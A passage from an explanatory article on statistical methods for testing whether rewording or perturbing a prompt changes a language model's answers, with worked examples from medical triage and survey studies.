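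With graded similarities, the cancellation is exact only if answers that mean A are as similar to each other as answers that mean B are. Some signal may therefore remain in practice, but the test will still be weak when the original answers are split almost evenly between A and B.

The energy-type distance, which Rauba and colleagues used in their later work on individual words, avoids this problem because it also includes the agreement among the altered prompt's answers. It is 0.32 in all three rows.

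### Kernel two-sample tests

Statisticians have a general version of this distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, which is a similarity function that works like a dot product between lists of features. For a kernel κ, original answers y and altered-prompt answers y′,

MMD² = E κ(y_1, y_2) + E κ(y′_1, y′_2) − 2 E κ(y, y′),

where E is the average over pairs. Equivalently, MMD is the distance between the average features of the two sets.

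If κ is 1 for two answers in the same meaning cluster and 0 otherwise, MMD² equals the energy-type distance. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar kernel to check whether a provider has changed the model behind an agent, a program in which the model chooses software tools. It classifies the agent's choice in each test situation and compares choices only within the same situation. With enough samples, this kernel can detect any change in how often the agent makes each choice.

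*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to test whether customers could detect from text alone that a model had been altered. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and some compress them to save money without telling customers. The paper's kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. Models continued 25 snippets from Wikipedia, and the test compared the full model's completions with those of compressed or watermarked versions. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. A kernel that counted only identical completions did worse, since small samples of long texts may contain no duplicates.

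They then tested 31 commercial services based on four Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. To avoid penalising a service for a harmless difference in number format, they compared each one with two acceptable versions of the model and flagged it only if it differed from both. The distance was useful as well as the p-value, because it showed that one company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

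This kernel suits their question because a customer may want to know about any change, but it doesn't compare meanings. "See a doctor today" and "Please see a doctor today" have no word in the same position, so they would score zero. Gao and colleagues point out that the choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. To test for semantic drift, an evaluator can keep the formula and the shuffling but use a kernel based on meaning clusters or on an encoder trained to compare answers.

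Several successors also check whether a service has changed. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one completion per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 completions from a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's completion among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. However, the tester needs the trusted copy's token probabilities, and the rank reflects how probable a wording is, not what it means.

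*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that repeats the test every few hours. In each round, it sends 800 short requests, computes the energy distance between the new answers and a baseline for each prompt, and adds up the distances. The test shuffles answers only within the same prompt. In trials, the monitor detected changes to the model, its version, its number format or the software running it in the next round. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests.

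Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator checks for p below 0.05 after each of five equal batches of answers and stops at the first success, the false alarm rate is about 14% when nothing has changed. Leshin and colleagues combine the evidence using e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no change. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 5%, and methods built on e-values can keep this guarantee however often the evaluator checks.

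In real use, the monitor detected changes in one provider's version of Kimi K2 in nearly every round in November 2025, but never in the version run by the model's developer. Leshin and colleagues warn that changes in hardware and server load can make it hard to tell a single change from constant instability.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an evaluator asks ten times under each prompt in the symptom example and gets the expected seven As and three Bs from the original, and three As and seven Bs from the rewording. Fisher's exact test keeps the totals of ten As and ten Bs fixed. There are 184,756 ways to divide these answers into two groups of ten, and the first group gets seven or more As in 16,526 of them, or 8.9%. Including equally uneven divisions in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.18. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator can't conclude that the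 rewording had an effect.

With forty answers per prompt and the same proportions, the p-value is 0.0007. A chi-squared test, which uses an approximation, gives 0.0003.

Because samples don't always match the expected proportions, Fisher's test would detect this reversal of advice only about 24% of the time with ten answers per prompt, compared with about 94% with forty.

The required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shift. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.7 to 0.3 at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 24 answers per prompt. A change from 0.7 to 0.6 requires about 360. If a judge model mislabels 10% of the answers, the shift from 0.7 to 0.3 looks like one from 0.66 to 0.34, and the evaluator needs over 50% more answers. With a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests, each test needs about 2.3 times as many answers as it would alone.

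To test whether a perturbation matters in general, the evaluator can sample a few answers to each of many prompts, as Gao and colleagues did. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts are too few to conclude much about any one prompt, but small shifts on many prompts add up to strong evidence.

### Testing a prompt against itself

Testing two independent samples from the same prompt against each other is a useful check on the whole procedure. Over many repetitions, p should fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. A sound test would produce 11 or more such false alarms in 100 repetitions only about 1% of the time, so a count that high suggests a fault, such as a server whose output changed between the samples. A very low count does not necessarily indicate a fault. In the symptom example, with ten answers per prompt, Fisher's test raises a false alarm only about 1% of the time because so few different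 results are possible.

*Testing for LLM response differences* used this check and found a problem that it can't fix. The researchers told Llama 3 8B that "RA Fisher was a statistician" and asked whether he was great, allowing only yes or no. Comparing the prompt with itself gave the p-values one would expect. Then they compared it with a version that had "R.A." instead of "RA". With 168,700 answers to each, the share of yeses was 87.0% for the first and 94.8% for the second, and the p-value was practically zero. (A caption in the paper also has the second question ending in "a great man", which could explain part of the shift.)

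The output distributions did differ, so this was not a false alarm in the statistical sense. An evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size with about 210 answers per prompt. But most users would not expect two dots to matter, and an evaluator learns little about a particular edit from a test that rejects for almost any edit, given enough answers. Free-text answers from Gemma 2 2B showed the same problem. An energy test on their embeddings rejected too often when only the dots had changed.

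They propose a different null hypothesis, that the new prompt behaves like at least one of a set of harmless rewordings. For yes-or-no answers, their test compares the new prompt's share of yeses with the share for each sampled rewording, and rejects the null hypothesis if even the smallest gap exceeds a threshold. The set included changes such as adding "Professor" or writing out "Ronald". The test mostly stopped reacting to the dots, but it still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It also needed many answers. One run used 192,307 for each of 26 rewordings, with a threshold of 8.5 percentage points.

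An evaluator could use the same idea with fewer answers by ranking distances. Suppose they measure the distance from the original prompt to each of 19 harmless rewordings and to the perturbation, using the same number of fresh answers for each. If the perturbation were another rewording of the same kind, it would have the largest of the 20 distances only 5% of the time. This works with any distance measure, but the conclusion depends on how well the rewordings are chosen.

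### Showing that nothing important changed

Sometimes the evaluator hopes to show that a perturbation has no effect, for example that a typo doesn't alter medical advice. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, though researchers often treat it as if it were. *LANTERN* (2026) compares the word frequencies of original and perturbed test questions, gets a p-value of 0.975, and concludes that both sets follow the same distribution. In their later work on individual words, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five most influential words in a clinical prompt had a significant effect, and took this as confirmation that the model was stable.

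Suppose seven of ten answers to the original prompt are A, and so are seven of ten answers to the reworded prompt. The p-value is 1, the highest possible. But a 90% confidence interval for the difference in the probability of A runs from about −34 to +34 percentage points, so the rewording could still have a large effect.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two distributions differ by a meaningful amount and looks for evidence against it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) states this null hypothesis as D ≥ θ, where D is the distance between the distributions and θ is the smallest difference that would matter. Rejecting it gives evidence that the difference is smaller than θ. A small sample therefore makes it harder to declare two prompts equivalent, whereas in an ordinary test it makes a finding of "no difference" more likely.

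The simplest version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. The evaluator tests whether the effect is above −θ and whether it is below θ, and declares equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −θ and θ. Suppose a change of 10 percentage points would matter in the symptom example. Forty answers per prompt are not enough even if both samples contain 28 As, because the interval is still ±17 points. If the rewording truly has no effect, the evaluator needs about 360 answers per prompt for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

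Two one-sided tests (TOST) work for a single number such as the probability of A. To compare whole distributions, Liu and Gandy use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the distance. They find that an existing test based on a normal approximation can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin or the sample is small. Their alternative estimates the chance variation by resampling the data, which controls the error rate but requires more data to detect equivalence.

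A margin in units of MMD is hard to relate to users' experience. With meaning clusters, the evaluator can convert it into a change in how often each meaning appears. If there are two meanings, a shift of 10 percentage points corresponds to an MMD² of 0.02. For sentence embeddings, which have no such formula, Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin θ to the smallest effect that the test could detect with a chosen power. That margin depends on what the sample can resolve, and it may be far larger than any change a patient would consider unimportant.

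*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each result would pass, but interprets it only as ruling out larger effects. In one replication with 33 cases, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations and the margin was ±0.43. The paper calls this result inconclusive because an effect of 0.4 would be too large to ignore.

Even with a margin set in advance, an equivalence test accounts only for the kinds of variation in the data. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared systems on 635 rules with a margin of 5 percentage points. It found a system based on GPT-5.3-chat equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best system based on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to count as equivalent. Each system answered every rule once, with greedy decoding. The intervals therefore account for the choice of rules but,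 as the paper acknowledges, not for randomness in generation or changes in the prompt's wording. Two systems could also pass the same number of rules but not the same ones, so an evaluator who wants to rule out semantic drift has to set the margin on the distance between the answers.

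## When should the answer change, and when should it stay the same?

A test that uses only harmless edits, such as typos and paraphrases, can't distinguish a reliable model from one that gives the same answer regardless of input. A program that replied "see a doctor today" to every message would score perfectly on any such test, even though its answer wouldn't change when the user said the symptom had gone away.

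The test therefore needs control perturbations, which should not change the answer's meaning, and target perturbations, which should. In the symptom example, changing the user's name is a control, and adding that the user has started coughing up blood is a target. The evaluator should classify the perturbations before seeing any answers, because a change is easy to justify afterwards.

### Stating the relation in advance

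Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the right output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but a sine program should return the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If it doesn't, the program has a fault.

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, applied the idea to language models. Write M for the model, x for an input text and P for a perturbation. Their templates include these relations:

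- M(x) = M(P(x)), for edits that preserve meaning, such as swapping letters;
- M(x) ≠ M(P(x)), for edits that change it, such as replacing words with antonyms;
- D(M(x), M(P(x))) ≤ α, for generated text, where D is a distance and α a threshold.

Hyun and colleagues tested PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For question answering and summarization, they set the threshold at a similarity of 0.6 between sentence embeddings. Llama 2's summaries failed 99% of the checks. That rate includes baseline variation, which they measured by repeating inputs 20 times but did not subtract.

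A threshold of 0.6 would also miss many reversals, as a similar threshold did in Frias's audit. *METAL* requires a change only in classification tasks. For generated text, an evaluator could add a relation requiring the distance between the two output distributions to exceed a threshold for every target.

Requiring only that the answer change is a weak requirement. If the user adds that the symptom is getting worse and the model switches from "see a doctor today" to "wait a few days", the model passes because its answer changed. A stricter requirement would specify the direction of the change, for example that a worsening symptom must never lower the probability of "see a doctor today".

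### Changing a patient's details

Rauba and colleagues used both kinds of perturbation in a medical test. They gave models a patient's details and asked for recommendations on cardiovascular disease under guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. One prompt describes John, a 70-year-old smoker with a total cholesterol of 6.7 mmol/L and a family history of the disease. The controls changed a patient's name or another detail that shouldn't affect the recommendations. The targets changed details such as cholesterol or diabetes enough to move the patient to a risk level with different recommendations.

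They ran a permutation test for each perturbation and counted a change as detected if the p-value was below a significance level α. For a set of controls C and a set of targets T, the false positive rate and true positive rate are

FPR = (number of controls with p < α) / |C|,

TPR = (number of targets with p < α) / |T|.

Suppose that at α = 0.05 the test detects a change for 8 of 100 controls and 60 of 100 targets, giving rates of 0.08 and 0.60. Lowering α to 0.01 might reduce them to 0.02 and 0.35. Plotting the target rate against the control rate as α goes from 0 to 1 gives a curve. The area under it is the probability that a random target has a lower p-value than a random control, with ties counting as half. The program with one fixed answer always gets a p-value of 1, so its area is 0.5, the same as for a model that reacts equally to everything.

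This test can give a false positive by chance or because the model actually responded to something irrelevant. At α = 0.05, chance alone could account for about 5 of the 8 detected controls.

Rauba and colleagues found that Phi-3 detected the largest share of targets when they allowed a false positive rate of 1%, but Mistral-7B did at 5%. An evaluator should therefore choose the rate before comparing models, by weighing the harm of an unwarranted change against that of a missed one. A rate as low as 1% also requires many controls. With only 100, a single false positive raises the rate from 0% to 1%, so a ranking at that rate can depend on one or two edits.

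The area under the curve can be computed without choosing a rate, but Rauba and colleagues recommend it only for comparing models on the same test. The area depends on which edits the test uses, because an edit that gives a healthy patient diabetes should be easier to detect than a small change that moves cholesterol across a threshold.

Deciding which edits should change the answer takes medical knowledge. In one pair of prompts, John's body mass index changes from 30, the usual cut-off for obesity, to 29. But John already has several more serious risk factors, so the recommendations probably shouldn't change.

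The similarity score may also miss the most important difference between answers. All four sample answers tell John to stop smoking, but only two mention medication to lower cholesterol. That difference could matter most for John, yet the medication takes up only one sentence in a long answer and may hardly affect the embedding.

### Noise that looks like stability

A p-value depends on how much the answers vary as well as on how far their average shifts. Suppose two models recommend how many days a patient can wait before seeing a doctor, and a target perturbation shortens both models' recommended wait by two days on average. The standard deviation of repeated answers is one day for the first model and four days for the second. With ten answers per prompt, a t-test at the 5% level would detect the shift about 99% of the time for the first model and 18% of the time for the second.

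The noisier model therefore looks unresponsive. If a control had caused the same shift, the noisier model would have looked robust. The evaluator would need 16 times as many answers to measure its shift as precisely as the other model's.

This makes some of Rauba and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They describe the smaller models' answers as more variable, which should make changes harder to detect. Phi-3-mini's answers did not change detectably under any of the eight roles in their earlier experiment. This could mean that the roles had little or no effect, or that random variation hid the effect.

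Collecting more answers helps, but with enough answers even a trivial effect becomes significant, as happened when "RA Fisher" was changed to "R.A. Fisher". Both rates then approach 1. An evaluator can avoid this by ranking the perturbations by distance instead of p-value. The area under the curve is then the probability that a randomly chosen target moves the answers further than a randomly chosen control. More answers make this estimate more precise without pushing it towards any particular value.

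### Checking that a control is harmless

A false positive is evidence against the model only if the edit was harmless, and many edits in synonym attacks on classifiers were not. Hyun and colleagues found the same problem in their own perturbations, one of which turned a question about what is bad for the body into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" They therefore multiplied each relation's failure rate by the similarity between the original and perturbed texts, so that garbled inputs would count for less. This doesn't help when the edit adds "not", which reverses the meaning but leaves the similarity high.

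*perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides a shared catalogue of 68 named transformations in 11 families. Researchers often write their own code for an edit such as "typos", so results from different studies may not be comparable. With this tool, they can apply exactly the same edit across studies, except when a language model does the rewriting.

Tran also measured how well the transformations preserved meaning, using a judge model to compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The judge model rated the meaning as the same in every pair for the formatting, normalisation and padding families, and in 74% of pairs for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The average rate was 67% for transformations that were supposed to be harmless and 15% for those that deliberately changed the content. Because a judge could approve any two texts that look alike, Tran also recorded how many characters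 each edit changed.

The check exposed two defects in the transformations, which Tran corrected. It also shows that an evaluator can't treat everything in the catalogue as a control. Some low scores have an explanation. For example, the judge read an emotional opening as part of the message, but a model might reasonably respond to that opening too. It would be safer to check each altered prompt and discard those that fail.

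The judge also makes mistakes. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The check used only six input texts, so the rates for real prompts could be quite different.

### Patients' messages and medical advice

The effect of a harmless edit can depend on which decision the evaluator looks at. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether non-clinical features of a patient's message changed models' advice. They used 61 questions attached to cancer patients' records and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Their nine edits included swapping the patient's gender, making the patient sound uncertain or dramatic, and adding typos or stray spaces.

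Four models, including GPT-4, each generated three free-text replies to each version at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then gave each reply three yes-or-no labels: whether it told the patient to manage at home, whether it recommended a visit to a clinic or emergency department, and whether it called for a resource such as a test or referral. The researchers checked these labels by hand.

They also sampled new replies to the unedited messages and compared the rates of change. The table shows how much more often a recommendation changed after an edit than after resampling, in percentage points.

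| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Extra spaces had no significant effect on tests and referrals but clearly affected advice to manage at home. A clinic that used the model only to order tests could reasonably ignore the extra spaces, but they would matter to a patient deciding whether to stay at home. A single similarity score for the whole reply would mix these decisions together.

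The direction of a change matters too. Using clinicians' labels, the researchers counted how often a model switched to home care for a patient who needed more. The dramatic tone raised this rate by 5.9 points over resampling. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other switches corrected earlier mistakes. But the two kinds of switch don't cancel out for patients. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. (On a separate set of 1,333 diagnostic cases, accuracy did fall, by 5 to 9 points depending on the edit and the format.)

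Some of the edits may not have been harmless. For example, a doctor might want to see a patient who sounds unsure about their symptoms. The edits may also have contained errors. *The Medium is the Message* illustrates the extra-spaces edit with a message from a female patient in which the word "male" appears twice. This could be a printing error, but if the models received that text, the edit gave them contradictory information about the patient's sex.

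### Asking people to read the same edits

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested similar edits on human readers. In it, 36 medical students answered the same three questions about 800 case descriptions. Three students read each description, and no student saw two versions of the same case. If an edit changes the students' decisions as well, it is probably not a fair control.

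In one study, GPT-4 turned medical cases into doctor-patient conversations and then summarised them. With the summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. A test that treated the summaries as controls would give the models credit for stability, but the summaries may have left out symptoms that should have affected the advice. The researchers also suggest that models may understand model-written text better than people do.

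The study also concludes that students were steadier than models when the edit changed only gender or style. This conclusion is less certain because the study measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much the decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the edited one. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the decisions. Someone who recommends home care in 40% of cases can score up to 0.67 nats, while a model that recommends it in 2% of cases can't score above 0.10, even if it never changes a decision. The models in the study almost never recommended home care, so their low scores may partly reflect this limit. The comparison with resampling in *The Medium is the Message* is better evidence that models respond to such edits.

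### One edit, two expectations

Editing a prompt can justify changing one part of the answer but not another. For example, a patient might ask whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition, or whether they show that it is harmful. The two answers could reasonably emphasise different findings, but they should agree on what the trials found.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, built 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. They gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials with the positively and negatively framed versions of a question. A judge model then classified each free-text answer by the direction of the evidence: the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or the effect was uncertain.

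The two directions agreed 76.2% of the time when a model answered the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it answered one positive and one negative question. The average cosine similarity of the full answers fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, but an average can easily hide reversals. If framing reversed an extra 4.2% of conclusions and each reversal lowered the similarity by 0.1, the average would fall by about 0.004.

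### Consistent and correct

If each set of trials supports only one direction, at least one of any two conflicting answers must be wrong, so the rate of conflict sets a minimum error rate. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 28% of pairs of answers to differently framed questions conflicted, so at least 14% of the answers were wrong, leaving aside the judge's mistakes. Answers that agree may both be wrong, so frequent agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low.

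A model's advice can stay the same when it should and still be wrong. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, on 60 medical cases under 16 conditions each. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect on the advice, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Yet the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. A test that checked only whether race and gender changed the advice would have missed these errors.

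The advice did shift when family or friends played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. epocrates reports an odds ratio of 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 57%. Whether the advice should shift is debatable, since a relative's opinion might contain some information about how ill the patient is.

TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. If it gave the same reply every time, an evaluator would measure no semantic drift and would need a clinician's judgement of the case to discover that the advice was wrong.

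## How much variation comes from the prompt and how much from sampling?

A permutation test can show that rewording a prompt changed a model's answers, but not how large the change is relative to the variation from sampling. To compare the two, an evaluator can run each of several wordings multiple times, then split the variance of the answers into variance between wordings and variance within each wording.

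### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the symptom example, we can score an answer that means A ("see a doctor today") as 1 and an answer that means B ("wait a few days") as 0. Suppose half the answers come from the original prompt, which gives A with probability 0.7, and half from the rewording, which gives A with probability 0.3. The overall mean is 0.5, and every answer is 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.25.

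The law of total variance divides this figure in two. If Y is the value of an answer and P is the wording that produced it,

Var(Y) = Var( E[Y | P] ) + E[ Var(Y | P) ].

The first term is the variance of the wordings' means, 0.7 and 0.3. Each is 0.2 away from the overall mean, so the term is 0.04. The second term is the average variance within a wording. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for both wordings. Sampling therefore accounts for 84% of the total variance and the wording for 16%, even though the rewording reverses the usual advice.

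If there are more than two meanings, the evaluator can instead measure how often two answers differ in meaning. Two answers drawn at random from the combined answers to both wordings differ 50% of the time, while two answers to the same wording differ 42% of the time. The wording's share of the variation is 1 − 0.42/0.50, which is again 16%.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides a model's total uncertainty into uncertainty from paraphrasing and uncertainty from sampling, and uses the paraphrasing share to measure sensitivity to phrasing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate sampling noise from the noise due to a limited set of test questions.

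The two parts always add up to the total variance, but the label "sampling" can be misleading because rewording a prompt can also change how much the answers vary. If a rewording lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.5, the variance within a wording rises from about 0.05 to 0.25. The decomposition counts this increase as sampling variance, although the rewording caused it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that ambiguous prompts can spread a model's answers over several interpretations.

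### Why one run per wording is not enough

Running each prompt wording only once cannot show whether variation comes from the wording or from sampling. Suppose an evaluator tries ten wordings once each and gets five As and five Bs. Every wording might give A half the time, in which case the wording has no effect. Or five of the wordings might always give A and the other five always give B, in which case sampling has no effect.

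*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had only one run for each altered question, so they describe their estimate of the prompt's share of the variation as an upper bound.

Even with several runs per wording, a simple calculation exaggerates the effect of the wording. Suppose the evaluator tries a large number of wordings, half of which behave like the original in the symptom example and half like the rewording. After n runs of each, the wordings' observed means have an average variance of

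0.04 + 0.21/n.

With one run per wording, the variance of the wordings' averages is 0.25, so all the variance seems to come from the wording. With ten runs it is 0.061, which would put the wording's share at 24% instead of 16%. To correct this, the evaluator can estimate the variance within wordings from the repeated runs, divide it by the number of runs per wording, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. This requires at least two runs of each wording.

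Running each prompt more times doesn't make up for testing too few wordings. A hundred runs of each of two wordings would give a good estimate of how those two differ, but little information about how the model would respond to other wordings.

### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, used enough repeated runs to estimate how much variation came from the prompt and how much from sampling. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average over its ideas. They also counted the ideas in each response, a measure known as fluency.

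To divide up the variance, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model. The score of language model m on run r of prompt p is

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr.

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the amount by which model m tends to score above or below it, and β_p is the same for prompt p. The interaction (αβ)_mp allows a prompt to work better with some models than with others, and ε_mpr is the remaining difference between runs. Each term except μ has its own variance, and its share is that variance divided by the sum of all four variances. The table gives the shares in percent.

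| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Repeated runs | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The prompt mattered much more for originality than for the number of ideas. This is unsurprising, since the prompts asked for original ideas but not for any particular number of them.

An evaluator who tests a single model can leave out the first row and count the interaction as part of the prompt's effect, because the interaction reflects how each model responds to particular prompts. For a typical model, the prompt then accounts for about 82% of the variance in originality and 31% of the variance in the number of ideas.

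Most of the prompt's effect on originality came from real changes of strategy. One prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet and averaged 3.89, compared with 3.49 for the baseline. Another told it to avoid generic ideas and averaged 3.81. A model that writes more original ideas when told to is following instructions, so these are target perturbations.

Four of the other prompts were minor edits of the baseline. The one with typos averaged 3.48, and the one that banned titles and colons averaged 3.51. The published means and standard deviations imply that, across the baseline and these four edits, the prompt accounts for a little under half of the variation for a typical model, compared with 82% across all ten prompts. Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of harmless rewording, because the highest-scoring minor edit, at 3.63, asked for ideas that "go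 beyond typical uses", which could reasonably make the answers more original.

An originality score also doesn't measure meaning. Two responses with completely different ideas could both score 3.5, and the analysis would find no variation between them. Averaging hides still more variation, because the typical response contained dozens of ideas and replacing a few hardly changes the average. A measure that compared the ideas themselves would probably attribute a much larger share of the variation to repeated runs.

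The study covers only one creative task, and Haase and colleagues expect the shares to differ for programming or mathematics. They also used each provider's default settings, so the variance between runs depends on the temperature each provider chose.

### Mixing the wordings of a survey question

Repeating one prompt can greatly understate the variety of answers that a model gives to a question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied this problem in simulated surveys, which use language models as stand-ins for human respondents. In one experiment, they gave four small open models five open-ended tasks, such as naming the country's most important problem, a main news source or a city of residence. They made 200 calls at a temperature of 1 in each of three conditions:

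- the same prompt every time;
- the same prompt with one of six changes to its whitespace or punctuation;
- one of ten paraphrases of the prompt.

Compared with the fixed prompt, the whitespace and punctuation changes raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.01 nats, and the paraphrases raised it by 0.98. Answers that differed only in case, punctuation or articles counted as the same.

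An entropy of H nats corresponds to e^H equally likely answers, so a gain of 0.98 multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. The gain was usually largest where the fixed prompt produced little variety. When Qwen3-8B named a city of residence, paraphrasing raised the entropy from 0.38 to 2.37, equivalent to going from one or two equally likely cities to nearly eleven.

Resampling a prompt mostly produces the answers that the prompt makes likely, and there can be very few of them. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. On some of these tasks, the top two logits were more than 14 apart. With a gap of 14, the second option would come up about once in 1.2 million draws at a temperature of 1. Raising that to 30% would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows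 at most 2.

A paraphrase changes the logits, so it can make a different answer the most likely. If the original prompt in the symptom example almost always gave A and the rewording almost always gave B, a thousand runs of the original might all give A, but one run of each wording would usually produce both answers.

Entropy can be divided much as variance can. If each wording supplies an equal share of the answers, the entropy of the pooled answers is the average entropy within the wordings plus a term for the differences between them. In the symptom example, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.61 is within the wordings and 0.08 is between them. Wording therefore accounts for 12% of the entropy, compared with 16% of the variance.

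The gain of 0.98 nats was measured against one fixed prompt, so it combines the variation between wordings with any difference in entropy between that prompt and the average paraphrase. For OLMo-2's news sources, mixing paraphrases lowered the entropy from 4.65 to 4.05. A mixture can't have less entropy than the average of its parts, so the individual paraphrases probably gave less varied answers, on average, than the fixed prompt did. In other cases, the fixed prompt may have produced unusually little variation, which would inflate the gain. Separating these effects would require the entropy for each paraphrase, but each received only about 20 calls, too few to estimate it reliably.

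The experiment also compared answers as strings, so "healthcare" and "access to health care" would count as different answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from models copying words from the paraphrases. Grouping the answers by meaning first would avoid this.

Wording also adds variation when the measure is whether an answer is correct. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and compared pairs from the same wording with pairs from different wordings. Pairs from different wordings differed in correctness more often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same one. If those wordings are a sample from a large set, the wording accounts for about 62% of the variance in correctness within a question.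 (The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for variation of either kind.)

### Seeds and prompts in a survey of values

Researchers also use survey questions to decide which country's values a model's answers most resemble. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether such comparisons are reliable. They put ten questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as religion and trust, to 12 models. For each question, they measured three standard deviations:

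- σ_seed, across ten runs of one prompt with different random seeds;
- σ_prompt, across 30 prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent;
- σ_culture, across the models' average answers.

They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored, and the median was 0.87. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B's position on a map of cultural values by as much as 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distances between countries.

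Nguyen and Ahmad describe the contribution from seeds as generally modest, which suggests that the prompt mattered more. However, they ran the open models at a temperature of 1 when comparing seeds and at zero when comparing prompts. Decoding at zero is greedy, which can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. In the symptom example, greedy decoding would always produce A for the original and B for the rewording, so the standard deviation between wordings would be 0.5 instead of 0.2.

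Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with deterministic settings, so its variation across seeds was zero by construction. The GPT-4o models answered each of the 30 prompts once at their default temperature, so their σ_prompt includes sampling noise as well as the effect of the prompt.

The formula also adds standard deviations, although independent sources combine by adding their variances. If σ_seed and σ_prompt are both 0.5, their sum is 1, but the combined standard deviation is about 0.71. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound, so some of the 49 ratios above 1 might fall below 1 if the combined standard deviation were used instead.

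Their results still show that the amount of noise depends on the survey question's own wording. When they asked about "the role of God", the median ratio for that question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's original wording, "How important is God".

### Fifty rounds of rephrasing

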